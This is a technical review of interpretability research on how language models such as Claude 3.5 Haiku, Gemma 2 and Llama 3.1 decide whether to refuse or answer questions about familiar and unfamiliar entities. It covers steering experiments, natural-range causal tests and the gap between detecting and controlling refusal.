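In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppresses the model's tendency to say "I can't answer". But a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact the user wants. For example, it may be able to give someone's occupation but not their school. If the suppression depends only on the name, it applies to both questions, and the model answers the one about school wrongly. Familiarity is still a useful guide to whether a model can answer, since the two usually go together, as in Che and Li's comparison of common and rare names.

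When a name comes before the question, a signal at the name can't reflect the question, because later words can't affect it. For example, the residual stream at "Jordan" is identical in "Michael Jordan was born in" and "Michael Jordan learned to drive in", even if the model can complete only the first sentence correctly. When the question comes before the name, the state at the name could reflect it. However, Ferrando and colleagues selected their recognition latents for separating known from unknown entities, not for separating answerable from unanswerable questions about the same entity.

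### The Karpathy and Batson prompts

The Anthropic researchers who drew the graphs for Batkin and Jordan also studied a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their team, Haiku apologised and said it could not confidently name one.

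The graph for Batson resembles the one for Batkin. Features for the assistant's role and two features that seem to represent unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are active. When the researchers activated them artificially, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features weakened and Haiku invented an answer. Raising the known-answer features further increased the effect.

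Several of the known-answer and known-entity features that are active on the Jordan prompt are also active on the Karpathy prompt, but more weakly. They inhibit the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, which became more active when the researchers suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features. After substantial suppression, Haiku refused to name a paper.

Weak recognition can be enough to keep the "can't answer" feature off. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chat format added 4 to this feature, an unfamiliar name added 2, and the known-answer features subtracted 7 for Jordan. Suppose the known-answer features subtract only 5 for Karpathy and the unfamiliar-name features stay off. The total is 4 − 5 = −1, which is below the threshold of zero, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive, as it is for Jordan. If an experimenter weakens the known-answer contribution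 to −3, the total rises to 1 and the feature becomes active.

This sum includes nothing about papers. If the −5 comes from the name alone, it is the same whether a user asks for Karpathy's field, which Haiku evidently knows, or for one of his papers.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The explanation has three premises: Haiku partly recognises Karpathy's name, this recognition suppresses the refusal, and Haiku then guesses a title that fits the information it has about him.

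The evidence for partial recognition is that the known-answer and known-entity features are active on this one prompt. It is less clear why. They might respond to the name, or their activity might reflect a rough, and here mistaken, estimate of whether the model can answer this particular question. Measuring them on many questions about Karpathy, including some that Haiku answers correctly, would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name.

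Recent models also sometimes claim to recognise people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for about 5%. These figures come from the models' replies, so they don't show whether any recognition features were active.

The main evidence for the suppressed refusal is that Haiku refuses once its known-answer features are reduced enough. Because the change must be substantial, as with the interventions on the Jordan prompt, it is uncertain how much the features contribute at their ordinary strength. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on a larger set of names, in tests in Polish. Steering obscure and invented names towards "familiar" cut refusals from 72.6% to zero and raised the share of fluent, made-up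 answers from 27% to 100%. Steering famous names the other way raised refusals from 23.8% to 100%. Steering by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal and garbled the text instead. These results are much stronger evidence that familiarity can suppress refusal than the slight effect of the known-entity latent in Gemma 2, although they still come from steering.

The third premise, that the model makes a plausible guess, is consistent with other models' errors. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, and 20–40% named something that appears with the question's entity more often than the correct answer does. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. The 40–70% range is weak evidence of a preference for famous answers because it extends from below 50% to above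 it.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested the role of fame more directly, using questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. For one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The study attributes the errors to specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an institution, award or field. The ImageNet paper fits this pattern because both it and Karpathy are closely associated with deep learning.

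Only the Karpathy prompt supports the three premises together, with the Batson prompt as a contrast, so the researchers claim only "some evidence" for the explanation. A larger test could ask Haiku for papers by several hundred researchers of varying fame. If the explanation is right, Haiku should give wrong titles most often for moderately familiar names, which are familiar enough to suppress the refusal but too little known for Haiku to recall a title.

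### Is the fact missing or just hard to retrieve?

Alternatively, Haiku may have stored the titles of Karpathy's papers but fail to retrieve them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for such retrieval failures in three older models. They translated the MLP outputs at the entity token into words and checked whether the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer. If it didn't, they attributed the error to missing knowledge, and otherwise to later attention heads that failed to select the right fact.

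By this rule, late failures made up 77.9% of errors in Llama 2, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J. The entity was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, as the ImageNet paper may be with Karpathy. But the rule is lenient, because in Llama 2 the right answer only has to rank in the top 1% of tokens (the top 320) in one of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, a randomly chosen token would pass 1 − 0.99³² = 28% of the time. The layers are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower, but some of the errors counted as late failures may still be due to missing knowledge.

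In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether 13 models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, without looking at the models' activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text that precedes the fact in the article. They counted a fact as stored if the model supplied it more than half the time. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (such as where a band first played, and which band first played there).

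GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. This difference suggests that the storage test measures something real. The recall test is strict, however, because a model that answers both forward questions correctly but gets one reverse question wrong does not count as recalling the fact.

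A page's popularity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. A familiar name may therefore be a better sign that the model can recall a fact than that it has stored it.

In the Karpathy example, Haiku may have given the wrong title because retrieval failed late or because it never stored a title. Late retrieval failure doesn't explain why Haiku didn't refuse, because its reply begins "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", so it had started to answer several words before it had to produce the title. Suppressed refusal could explain that opening. If Haiku could pick out Karpathy's papers from a list, or complete a reference that begins with his name, it would probably have the title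 stored.

### Training a model to refuse its own mistakes

If a model's refusals depend on whether it is recalling something about the entity, it should be hard to teach it to refuse only wrong answers about familiar names. Cheang and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which its errors had made little use of the name, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each kind:

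| New questions, by the model's original answer | Refused after training |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with little use of the name | 82% |
| Wrong, driven by associations with the name | 28% |
| Correct | 29.5% |

The trained model was no more likely to refuse when an association had misled it than when its original answer was correct. Training it directly on association-driven errors helped little, and it then refused in only 33% of new cases of this kind. These results would be expected if refusal depends on whether the model recalls something rather than on whether what it recalls is true. But 1,000 examples may also have been too few for the model to learn a subtler distinction.

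Brzezinka found a similar difficulty within a set of 42 famous Polish athletes. In every model, a probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it was unreliable at separating the athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. On this second task, the AUROC was 0.929 in one comparison for the largest model, but the "wrong" group contained only nine athletes. The AUROC was 0.584 in the comparison with the most evenly sized groups, which was for the smallest model.

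### A signal of uncertainty just before the answer

A better signal of whether the model can answer should depend on the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues searched for one in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model with 18 layers. They read the latents of an SAE at layer 13 on the word "model" in the marker that opens the reply, after the model has processed the whole question.

They removed all questions that the model refused and compared the remaining correct and wrong answers. They left out basketball players, because the model refused almost all questions about them. For each latent, they calculated a t-statistic on the training half of the data:

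t = (μ_correct − μ_error) / √(σ²_correct / n_correct + σ²_error / n_error)

Here μ is the latent's average activation, σ² its variance and n the number of answers in each group. A latent scores highly if its activation differs between correct and wrong answers by much more than chance variation would produce. As with the recognition latents, they chose the one whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

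On the test set, this "unknown" latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. With a threshold set on separate data, its F1 score was 0.72. F1 combines the share of errors the latent detects with the share of its error predictions that are correct. The latent also raises the probability of words related to being unknown. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

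The latent differs from the recognition latents in what it can respond to:

| | Recognition latents | "Unknown" latent before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token of the name | Just before the reply |
| Groups compared | Known and unknown entities | Correct and wrong answers |
| Basis for selection | How often the latent fires | How strongly it fires |

In the Karpathy case, a recognition latent could indicate that the name is familiar while an uncertainty latent indicates that the model has not recalled a title. Nobody has reported both signals on that prompt, and Haiku's features are not the same as Gemma's.

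The "unknown" latent may also partly measure familiarity. Models make more errors about obscure entities, so a signal that only reflected how familiar the name was would also predict errors. A stricter test would compare correct and wrong answers about the same entity. Because the analysis excluded refusals, the model had answered in every case where the latent flagged an error. Some internal uncertainty is therefore not enough to make this model refuse.

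### How models respond to invented and rare concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models on concepts that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms to produce 62,411 invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked the models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They used another model to check whether each reply declined to answer or disputed the concept, and counted all other replies as hallucinations.

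Six widely used open models answered the full set. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about existence and 33.4% on questions about meaning. Across all questions, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Smaller samples of about 1,000 concepts allowed comparisons with other models, including newer ones:

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Terms: when did it originate? |
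|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Newer and larger models were not always more reliable. Llama's hallucination rate on the meaning of terms rose to 50.9% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

The gap between existence and meaning questions is weak evidence against a gate driven by the name, because the model can answer "No" to an existence question without refusing. The gap between meaning and date questions is more informative. The name is the same and the model should decline both, so whether it declines evidently depends on the question as well. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows more plausible answers, and a model can often assemble a definition from the parts of an invented term.

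They also compared invented concepts with real ones that occurred at most 15 times in the document collection. Models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline those about rare ones, with a correlation of 0.777 across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The correlation between invented and common concepts was only 0.306. Some of the models that hallucinated least were also more likely to decline questions about common concepts, so part of their good performance may come from a general tendency to decline.

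Jung and Gonen manually checked 64 replies in which a model declined to answer, and 11 still contained false claims about related things.

PhantomBench measures models' behaviour but not the mechanisms that produce it. If a model defines "entermolecule chemistry", the familiar word "chemistry" may have activated something like Haiku's known-answer features, or the model may have little default tendency to refuse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to record and change the model's activations on the same prompts.

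## Whether the signals matter at their natural strength

Most of the evidence that recognition signals affect refusal comes from experiments that push a signal far beyond the values it takes on ordinary prompts. In October 2026, Che and Li objected that such experiments can't show what normally determines whether a model answers, because a large push may act through parts of the network that are otherwise idle.

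The steering of Gemma 2 2B shows how far an experiment can go. Ferrando and colleagues added at least 400 units of the unknown-entity latent's direction. This raises the latent's activation by much less than 400, because an SAE reads a latent with one set of weights, w_j, and writes it with another, d_j:

rise in activation = α (w_j · d_j) ≈ 400 × 0.2825 = 113

On 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's median value without steering was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. The published steering raises the latent's value to about 118.

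### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li require more evidence than researchers usually give for each of the four claims they distinguish:

| Claim | Usual evidence | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Association: the signal tracks the concept | It separates two groups in the data used to find it | It also separates them in new data |
| Control: changing the signal changes behaviour | Steering works at one strength | The effect appears at a measured value, which the researcher compares with the natural range |
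| Sufficiency: natural values reproduce the behaviour | Copying the signal in has some effect | The share of the natural difference that copying it in reproduces |
| Use: the model's own computation depends on the signal | Removing the signal has some effect | The share of the behaviour lost on removal, or recovered on restoring the signal |

They test sufficiency and use only with values that the signal takes on real prompts. Each test starts from a pair of questions of the same type, c₀ about a known entity and c₁ about an unknown one, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the signal's values on the two prompts. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model refuses prompt c when the signal has value z, and 0 if it doesn't. With E as the average over pairs, the natural difference in refusals is

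Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known entity's prompt, and removal does the reverse:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 matched questions about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installation raised refusals on the known-entity questions from 120 to 280, for a score of 160/179 = 0.89. Removal lowered refusals on the unknown-entity questions from 299 to 287, for a score of 12/179 = 0.07.

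The remaining test, downstream rescue, starts with an edit to an earlier layer that weakens both the signal and the tendency to refuse. The experimenter then restores the signal's natural value at its usual layer while leaving the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the outcome under the earlier edit and Y_UR the outcome after restoration, then

rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

In Llama, the earlier edit lowered refusals from 299 to 249, and restoring the signal raised them to 262. This recovered 13 of the 50 lost refusals, for a score of 0.26.

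Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as their measure of use, because either test can miss a signal that matters. Suppose signals A and B are both on for unknown names and both off for known ones, and the earlier edit turns both off. The scores for A then depend on how the model combines the two:

| Rule in the model | Installation of A | Removal of A | Rescue with A |
|---|---|---|---|
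| Refuse if either signal is on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse only if both are on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If either signal is enough to cause a refusal, removing A changes nothing because B is still on. If refusal requires both signals, restoring A alone can't bring it back.

### Raising the unknown-entity latent

The simplest test compares two strengths of the same edit. Che and Li asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 400 new questions about unknown entities, 100 for each entity type. They ran each question without an edit, with the unknown-entity latent near the top of its natural range, and with the latent at the value that the published steering reaches. The edits changed only the entity token.

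| Latent at the entity token | Refusals | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 (37.0%) | – |
| About 15.5, the 95th percentile of natural values | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| About 118, as in steering | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

At the natural value, the edit turned 18 answers into refusals and 12 refusals into answers, so the number of refusals changed little.

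The natural setting raised the latent by about 11 units from its median, and the high setting raised it by about 112. If refusals rose in proportion to the latent, the natural setting would add about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 observed. These figures therefore do not show that the high setting works through a separate mechanism. Whether or not it also works through other mechanisms, the latent's effect per unit is evidently too small to matter much over the range that real prompts produce.

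The test has two limits. First, it edits only the entity token, whereas the published steering also edits every later token of the prompt. No run holds the latent at a natural value across all of these tokens. Second, all the questions are about unknown entities, so the latent was already active on many of them, and the 37% may already include the refusals it normally causes. Copying the latent's value into questions about known entities avoids this second problem.

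### Copying the latents between prompts

One test of the known-entity latent measured accuracy rather than refusals. In the 500 pairs of questions with a common name and a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F", Che and Li copied activations at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt:

| Change to the rare-name prompt | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
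|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 (7.6 to 14.8) |
| Copy the full residual stream at the name | +10.6 (7.2 to 14.0) |
| Copy only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.6) |

The full copy recovers nearly all of the gain, so the edit was in the right place, but the latent recovers none of it. The upper end of the interval for the latent is about a seventh of the gain.

This is strong evidence that the latent doesn't carry the advantage of a common name, but weaker evidence that it doesn't gate recall. The full residual stream also contains facts about the game that early layers have added. If "BFP4F" doesn't cause the early layers to add those facts, later attention heads would have nothing to read even with the gate open, and accuracy would stay the same.

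To study refusals, Che and Li matched 148 known entities with 148 unknown ones. Gemma refused 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a natural difference of 41 questions, or 27.7 percentage points. They copied each latent's value from the known name to the unknown one and the reverse. Installation is meant to produce refusal, so for the known-entity latent it means giving the known name the unknown name's low value.

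| Latent | Test | Answers that became refusals | Refusals that became answers | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | Installation | 13 | 8 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) |
| Unknown-entity | Removal | 8 | 11 | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | Installation | 10 | 8 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) |
| Known-entity | Removal | 5 | 13 | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

All the intervals include zero, though the last one only barely does. The last row is also the most relevant to the gate hypothesis, because it tests whether giving an unfamiliar name the recognition signal of a familiar one suppresses the refusal. The best estimate is that doing so removes a fifth of the extra refusals.

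Che and Li's edits to the unknown-entity latent transferred little of the difference in refusals between paired prompts, even though the edits were larger than the latent's natural difference. That difference averaged 4.59, which by the SAE's formula corresponds to 4.59 units of the latent's direction. Che and Li had to add about 3.5 times as much to change the encoder's output for the latent by 4.59.

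### Directions taken from the average difference

A single latent may be a poor stand-in for whatever information the model has about familiarity. To check this, Che and Li also tested a direction v that does not depend on an SAE: the difference between the average residual streams at the entity token for known and unknown names. They then copied a name's component along v, written q below, from one prompt to its partner:

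x_new = x + (q − v · x) v / ‖v‖²

They fitted these directions in layer 15 of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using different entities from those in the test.

| Model | Pairs | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |

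The component affects refusals at its natural values. In Llama, giving a known name an unknown name's component produces almost the full difference in refusals. In Gemma, the reverse edit has the larger effect. Giving an unknown name a known name's component eliminates 25 of the 41 extra refusals.

The Gemma result is stronger evidence than the Llama result that recognition suppresses refusal. In Llama, making an unknown name look familiar along this direction prevents only 12 of 179 extra refusals. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding the known-entity direction did not reduce Llama's refusals.

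Gemma's scores resemble those expected of a model that refuses only when several signals are on together. One of these might be the recognition signal and another the absence of a retrieved answer, but the tests don't show what the signals are. Llama's installation and removal scores resemble those expected of a model in which any one of several signals is enough to cause refusal. Its low rescue score doesn't fit, because such a model should score near 1. Either most of the effect of the earlier edit in layer 12 reached the reply without passing through the direction in layer 15, or later layers counteracted the restoration.

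Tests that swap values can also overstate a signal's role. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when the tested direction mixes one that detects a concept with an unrelated one that can change the output. Suppose known names have the coordinates (−1, 0) and unknown names (1, 0). The first coordinate detects familiarity but has no effect on the output, while the second can trigger a refusal but is 0 on every real prompt. Giving a known name the unknown name's value along the diagonal between the two axes moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model may now refuse because the second coordinate changed, even though that coordinate never differs between known and unknown names on real prompts.

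Sutter and colleagues found such directions in tests of grammar and two-digit addition, after training them to change the output as intended. Che and Li's directions are less vulnerable because they come from average differences. In the example, the average difference lies entirely along the detecting coordinate, so a swap along that coordinate would leave the other at 0.

However, an edit that uses the average difference adds, on average, roughly everything that distinguishes unknown names from known ones at that layer. This could include how common a name is, how much the model has stored about it and whether it looks like a real person's name. Llama's score of 0.89 shows that the combined difference at the entity token is enough to cause refusals, but it doesn't isolate a recognition signal.

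### Can these tests detect a signal that matters?

A weak score means little if every feature scores weakly when set to a natural value. As a first control, Che and Li used the direction they had fitted in Gemma 2 2B to instructions to answer or refuse. Setting this direction to its average value on the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts (95% interval 18 to 39), so edits within the natural range can change behaviour. However, they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, so it is a poor guide to how much an edit at a name should change behaviour.

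The other control used a rule of grammar. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, earlier research had identified 147 SAE features across six layers that help the model choose between verb forms, such as "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li swapped the values of all 147 features between singular and plural sentences, using nouns that had played no part in finding the features. They measured the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. This difference was 4.10 for singular subjects and −3.21 for plural ones, and installation moved the plural sentences to 3.71. The score is therefore

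(3.71 + 3.21) / (4.10 + 3.21) ≈ 0.95

Removal also scored 0.95, and rescue scored 0.88. Random sets of 147 features with similar firing rates changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65.

The scores depended partly on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model. When they adjusted the residual stream so that the SAE encoder's output almost exactly matched the requested values, the installation score fell to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so setting the feature values more accurately can leave the residual stream in a less natural state.

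The grammar control shows that a high score is possible, but it changes 147 features in six layers, while the entity tests change one latent in one layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It tested four chat models on pairs of true and false statements that differed in a single detail, and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict. In Llama 3 8B, giving one neuron its value from the opposite statement removed 53% of this preference. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, doing the same to two neurons removed 54–57%. A test with natural values can therefore detect when one or two units play a major role.

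*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also found effects with small edits. In Gemma 3, the edited activations stayed within the range of ordinary variation in direction and length, and the effects appeared at one token position but not at others.

Ordinary steering vectors can also have little effect at natural strength on tasks unrelated to names. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to natural size, they did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was strong, so the result shows how successful steering can work but not how often it works this way.

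In the same study, Shih and colleagues trained models to write down a running state while following a sequence of moves. They then shifted the internal representation of that state by the average difference between two states, without changing the visible text. On held-out examples, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% or 91% of the time, depending on the type of puzzle, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. This shows that the model uses the representation, because its later computation treats the new value as the state. If a model used its recognition signal in the same way, giving Batkin's signal Jordan's value would make the model treat Batkin as familiar, so it would attend more strongly to his name and be less likely to refuse.

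### Could the tests understate the latents?

The weak results for the two published latents have several possible explanations that would leave some form of the gate hypothesis standing.

The best-supported explanation is that the model spreads its recognition signal over many latents. In Gemma, removing the average-difference direction scored 0.61, while removing the unknown-entity latent scored 0.07. Both tests used the same 148 pairs, layer and token. So the model's refusals depend on something at the name that the latent mostly doesn't capture. The idea of a recognition signal is still viable, but an SAE latent that sorts names well can be a minor part of that signal.

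Another possibility is that later layers compensate for the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the problem with a component x that normally has the value u, and a later component f:

y = x + f

Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. The output y is normally u, and all of it comes from x. If an experimenter removes x by setting it to 0, f becomes u and y stays the same, even though the model normally relies on x. Now suppose f always equals −x. Removing x again has no effect, but in this case x never contributed anything to the output. Both cases give a removal score near zero, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

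Real models do compensate for deleted components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads in models from several families. Later components made up for part of the loss, but how much varied greatly between prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that some components that seem unimportant in the intact model become important once the main circuit is removed. Che and Li acknowledge that such compensation could explain Llama's low removal score and the weak rescue in both models.

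Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for apparent compensation. They changed the neurons behind the true-or-false verdict step by step, from their natural values to the opposite ones, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions. The contribution changed linearly for 68 of these directions, and 52 of those 68 opposed the neurons. These directions already oppose the signal in the unedited model, and their opposition fades as the signal does, rather than switching on after damage. If the same holds for recognition, a low removal score correctly measures the latent's net contribution. They tested only one task, so whether this holds for refusals remains open.

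Compensation may also explain why steering needs to be so strong. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but this correction began to weaken when they increased the output further. They suggest that steering may work only once it exceeds the network's capacity for correction.

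The next layer's correction is a weak defence of the latents' installation scores, because the same correction applies when nobody intervenes. On the Batkin prompt, the next layer can reverse part of the latent's ordinary value, and only what remains can contribute to the refusal. Copying that value into the Jordan prompt should give a similar result after correction. The defence works only if the correction depends on context, so that the next layer removes an "unknown" signal from a familiar name but keeps it for an unfamiliar one. Patrawala and colleagues propose such a mechanism, in which one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test it directly.

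A third possible explanation for the latents' small effect is that they were edited at only one token. Removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one layer and token had a far smaller effect than removing it everywhere, and the unknown-entity latent might likewise act through several tokens. But the gate hypothesis places the signal at the entity token, and other edits there had large effects, including the full copy in the alias test and the installation in Llama, so editing only one token can't by itself explain the small effect.

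*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* changed Gemma 4 12B's refusals in both directions with much smaller edits than Ferrando and colleagues used in Gemma 2, where the shift was about 200% as long as the residual-stream vector. In Gemma 4 12B, a shift of about 13% towards "familiar" ended all refusals of unknown names, and a shift of about 39% towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse every famous name. But these edits applied to every token, including those of the reply, and their size relative to the natural difference between known and unknown names is unclear. Brzezinka therefore does not treat the result as proof that the model's ordinary familiarity signal determines its refusals. Proof would require editing only the prompt and testing new names.

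Finally, the intervals are wide because there are only 148 pairs. The unknown-entity latent could account for none of the difference in refusals or a third of it. The data rule out a dominant role for either latent at this token, but not a modest one. If Che and Li had 400 pairs, as they did for Llama, and the estimates stayed the same, the intervals would shrink by about 40%. The interval for the known-entity latent's removal score would then be about 0.08 to 0.31, which excludes zero, but the interval for the unknown-entity latent's installation score would still include it.

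Like activation patching, all of these tests may also create an overall state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far edited states differ from natural ones for three common methods, including edits to SAE features and shifts along an average difference. For all three, edited states differed from natural states by more than natural states differ from each other. Keeping a feature within its natural range reduces the risk of artificial effects but doesn't remove it.

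### Which of the original conclusions survive

The audit confirms two of Ferrando and colleagues' conclusions. The latents separate known from unknown entities on new data, and strong steering with the unknown-entity latent makes the chat model refuse.

At natural strength, neither latent transfers more than a small part of the difference between known and unknown names. This undermines the inference that these latents are how the model normally decides to refuse. The evidence is now stronger for the broader claim that a signal at the name that varies with familiarity affects refusal, because the average-difference directions have clear effects at natural values. But these effects take different forms in the two models, and only Gemma shows the substantial suppression of refusals that the gate hypothesis predicts.

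Che and Li did not repeat the weight orthogonalisation. It lowered refusals without a large push, so the natural-range objection does not apply to it. The drop in refusals is compatible with the weak removal score, because orthogonalisation affects every token and can weaken other latents too. Restricting it to the tokens of the name would help to separate these explanations.

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku are open to the objection, because they too needed strengths well above the features' ordinary levels.

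No one has done a comparable audit of the effect on attention. Ferrando and colleagues used an α of 100 in their attention experiments, which raises the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B by about 28 units. This is roughly six times the average difference between known and unknown entities in the matched pairs. Refusal steering, at an α of 400, raised it by about 25 times that difference. The attention experiments therefore stayed closer to the natural range but still exceeded what a typical unfamiliar name produces.

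## Why detecting an unfamiliar name may not control refusal

A signal may fail to affect refusals because it is too weak, but it may also point in the wrong direction. A detection direction separates familiar from unfamiliar names. A control direction changes whether the model refuses when a researcher adds it to the residual stream. The two need not coincide, and the cosine measures how far apart they are:

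cos(d, r) = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

If direction d detects unfamiliar names, direction r raises the logits of refusal words, and their cosine is 0.12, then the two directions are about 83° apart. Adding 100 units of d moves the state only 12 units along r. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, positive or negative.

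Later layers can still turn a push along d into a refusal. Suppose a state has one coordinate for unfamiliarity and another for refusal, and an experimenter moves it from (0, 0) to (2, 0). If a later MLP copies the first coordinate into the second, the state becomes (2, 2) and the model refuses. If no later layer uses the first coordinate, the state stays at (2, 0) and the model answers. The cosine between the two axes is 0 in both networks, so it can't distinguish one network from the other.

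### Perfect detection with little control

Galeone and colleagues, whose probe perfectly separated invented from real entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, tried several ways of using this information to stop the model inventing answers:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Amplify an SAE feature in layer 22 by up to 50 times | No change in refusals, two correct answers lost |
| Remove the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate the groups | No change |
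| Add the average difference between invented and real entities | Fewer refusals |
| Add a direction built from cautious opening words | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |

The SAE feature was a good detector of invented entities, firing on 88% of them and on none of the real ones. The last intervention caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities.

The last direction comes from the model's output weights. Each token has a row in the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, and adding that row to the residual stream raises the token's logit. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows of five cautious opening words and subtracted the average for five confident ones. This direction also separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. They built a refusal direction the same way, from four refusal words and four compliant ones.

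The cosine between these two word-based directions was 0.12. The average-difference direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. The average-difference direction and the word-based detector can both detect invented entities, even though they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting an invented entity and acting on it are separate computations. They acknowledge, however, that the cosine between two directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. They compared this case with Gemma's tendency to wrap data in a code block. Steering with a word-based direction eliminated the wrapping on every query, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the average-difference direction for the same behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.20, and without steering the model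 refused every question about an invented entity.

### What the word lists contribute

The word lists overlap, which affects the cosine directly:

| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

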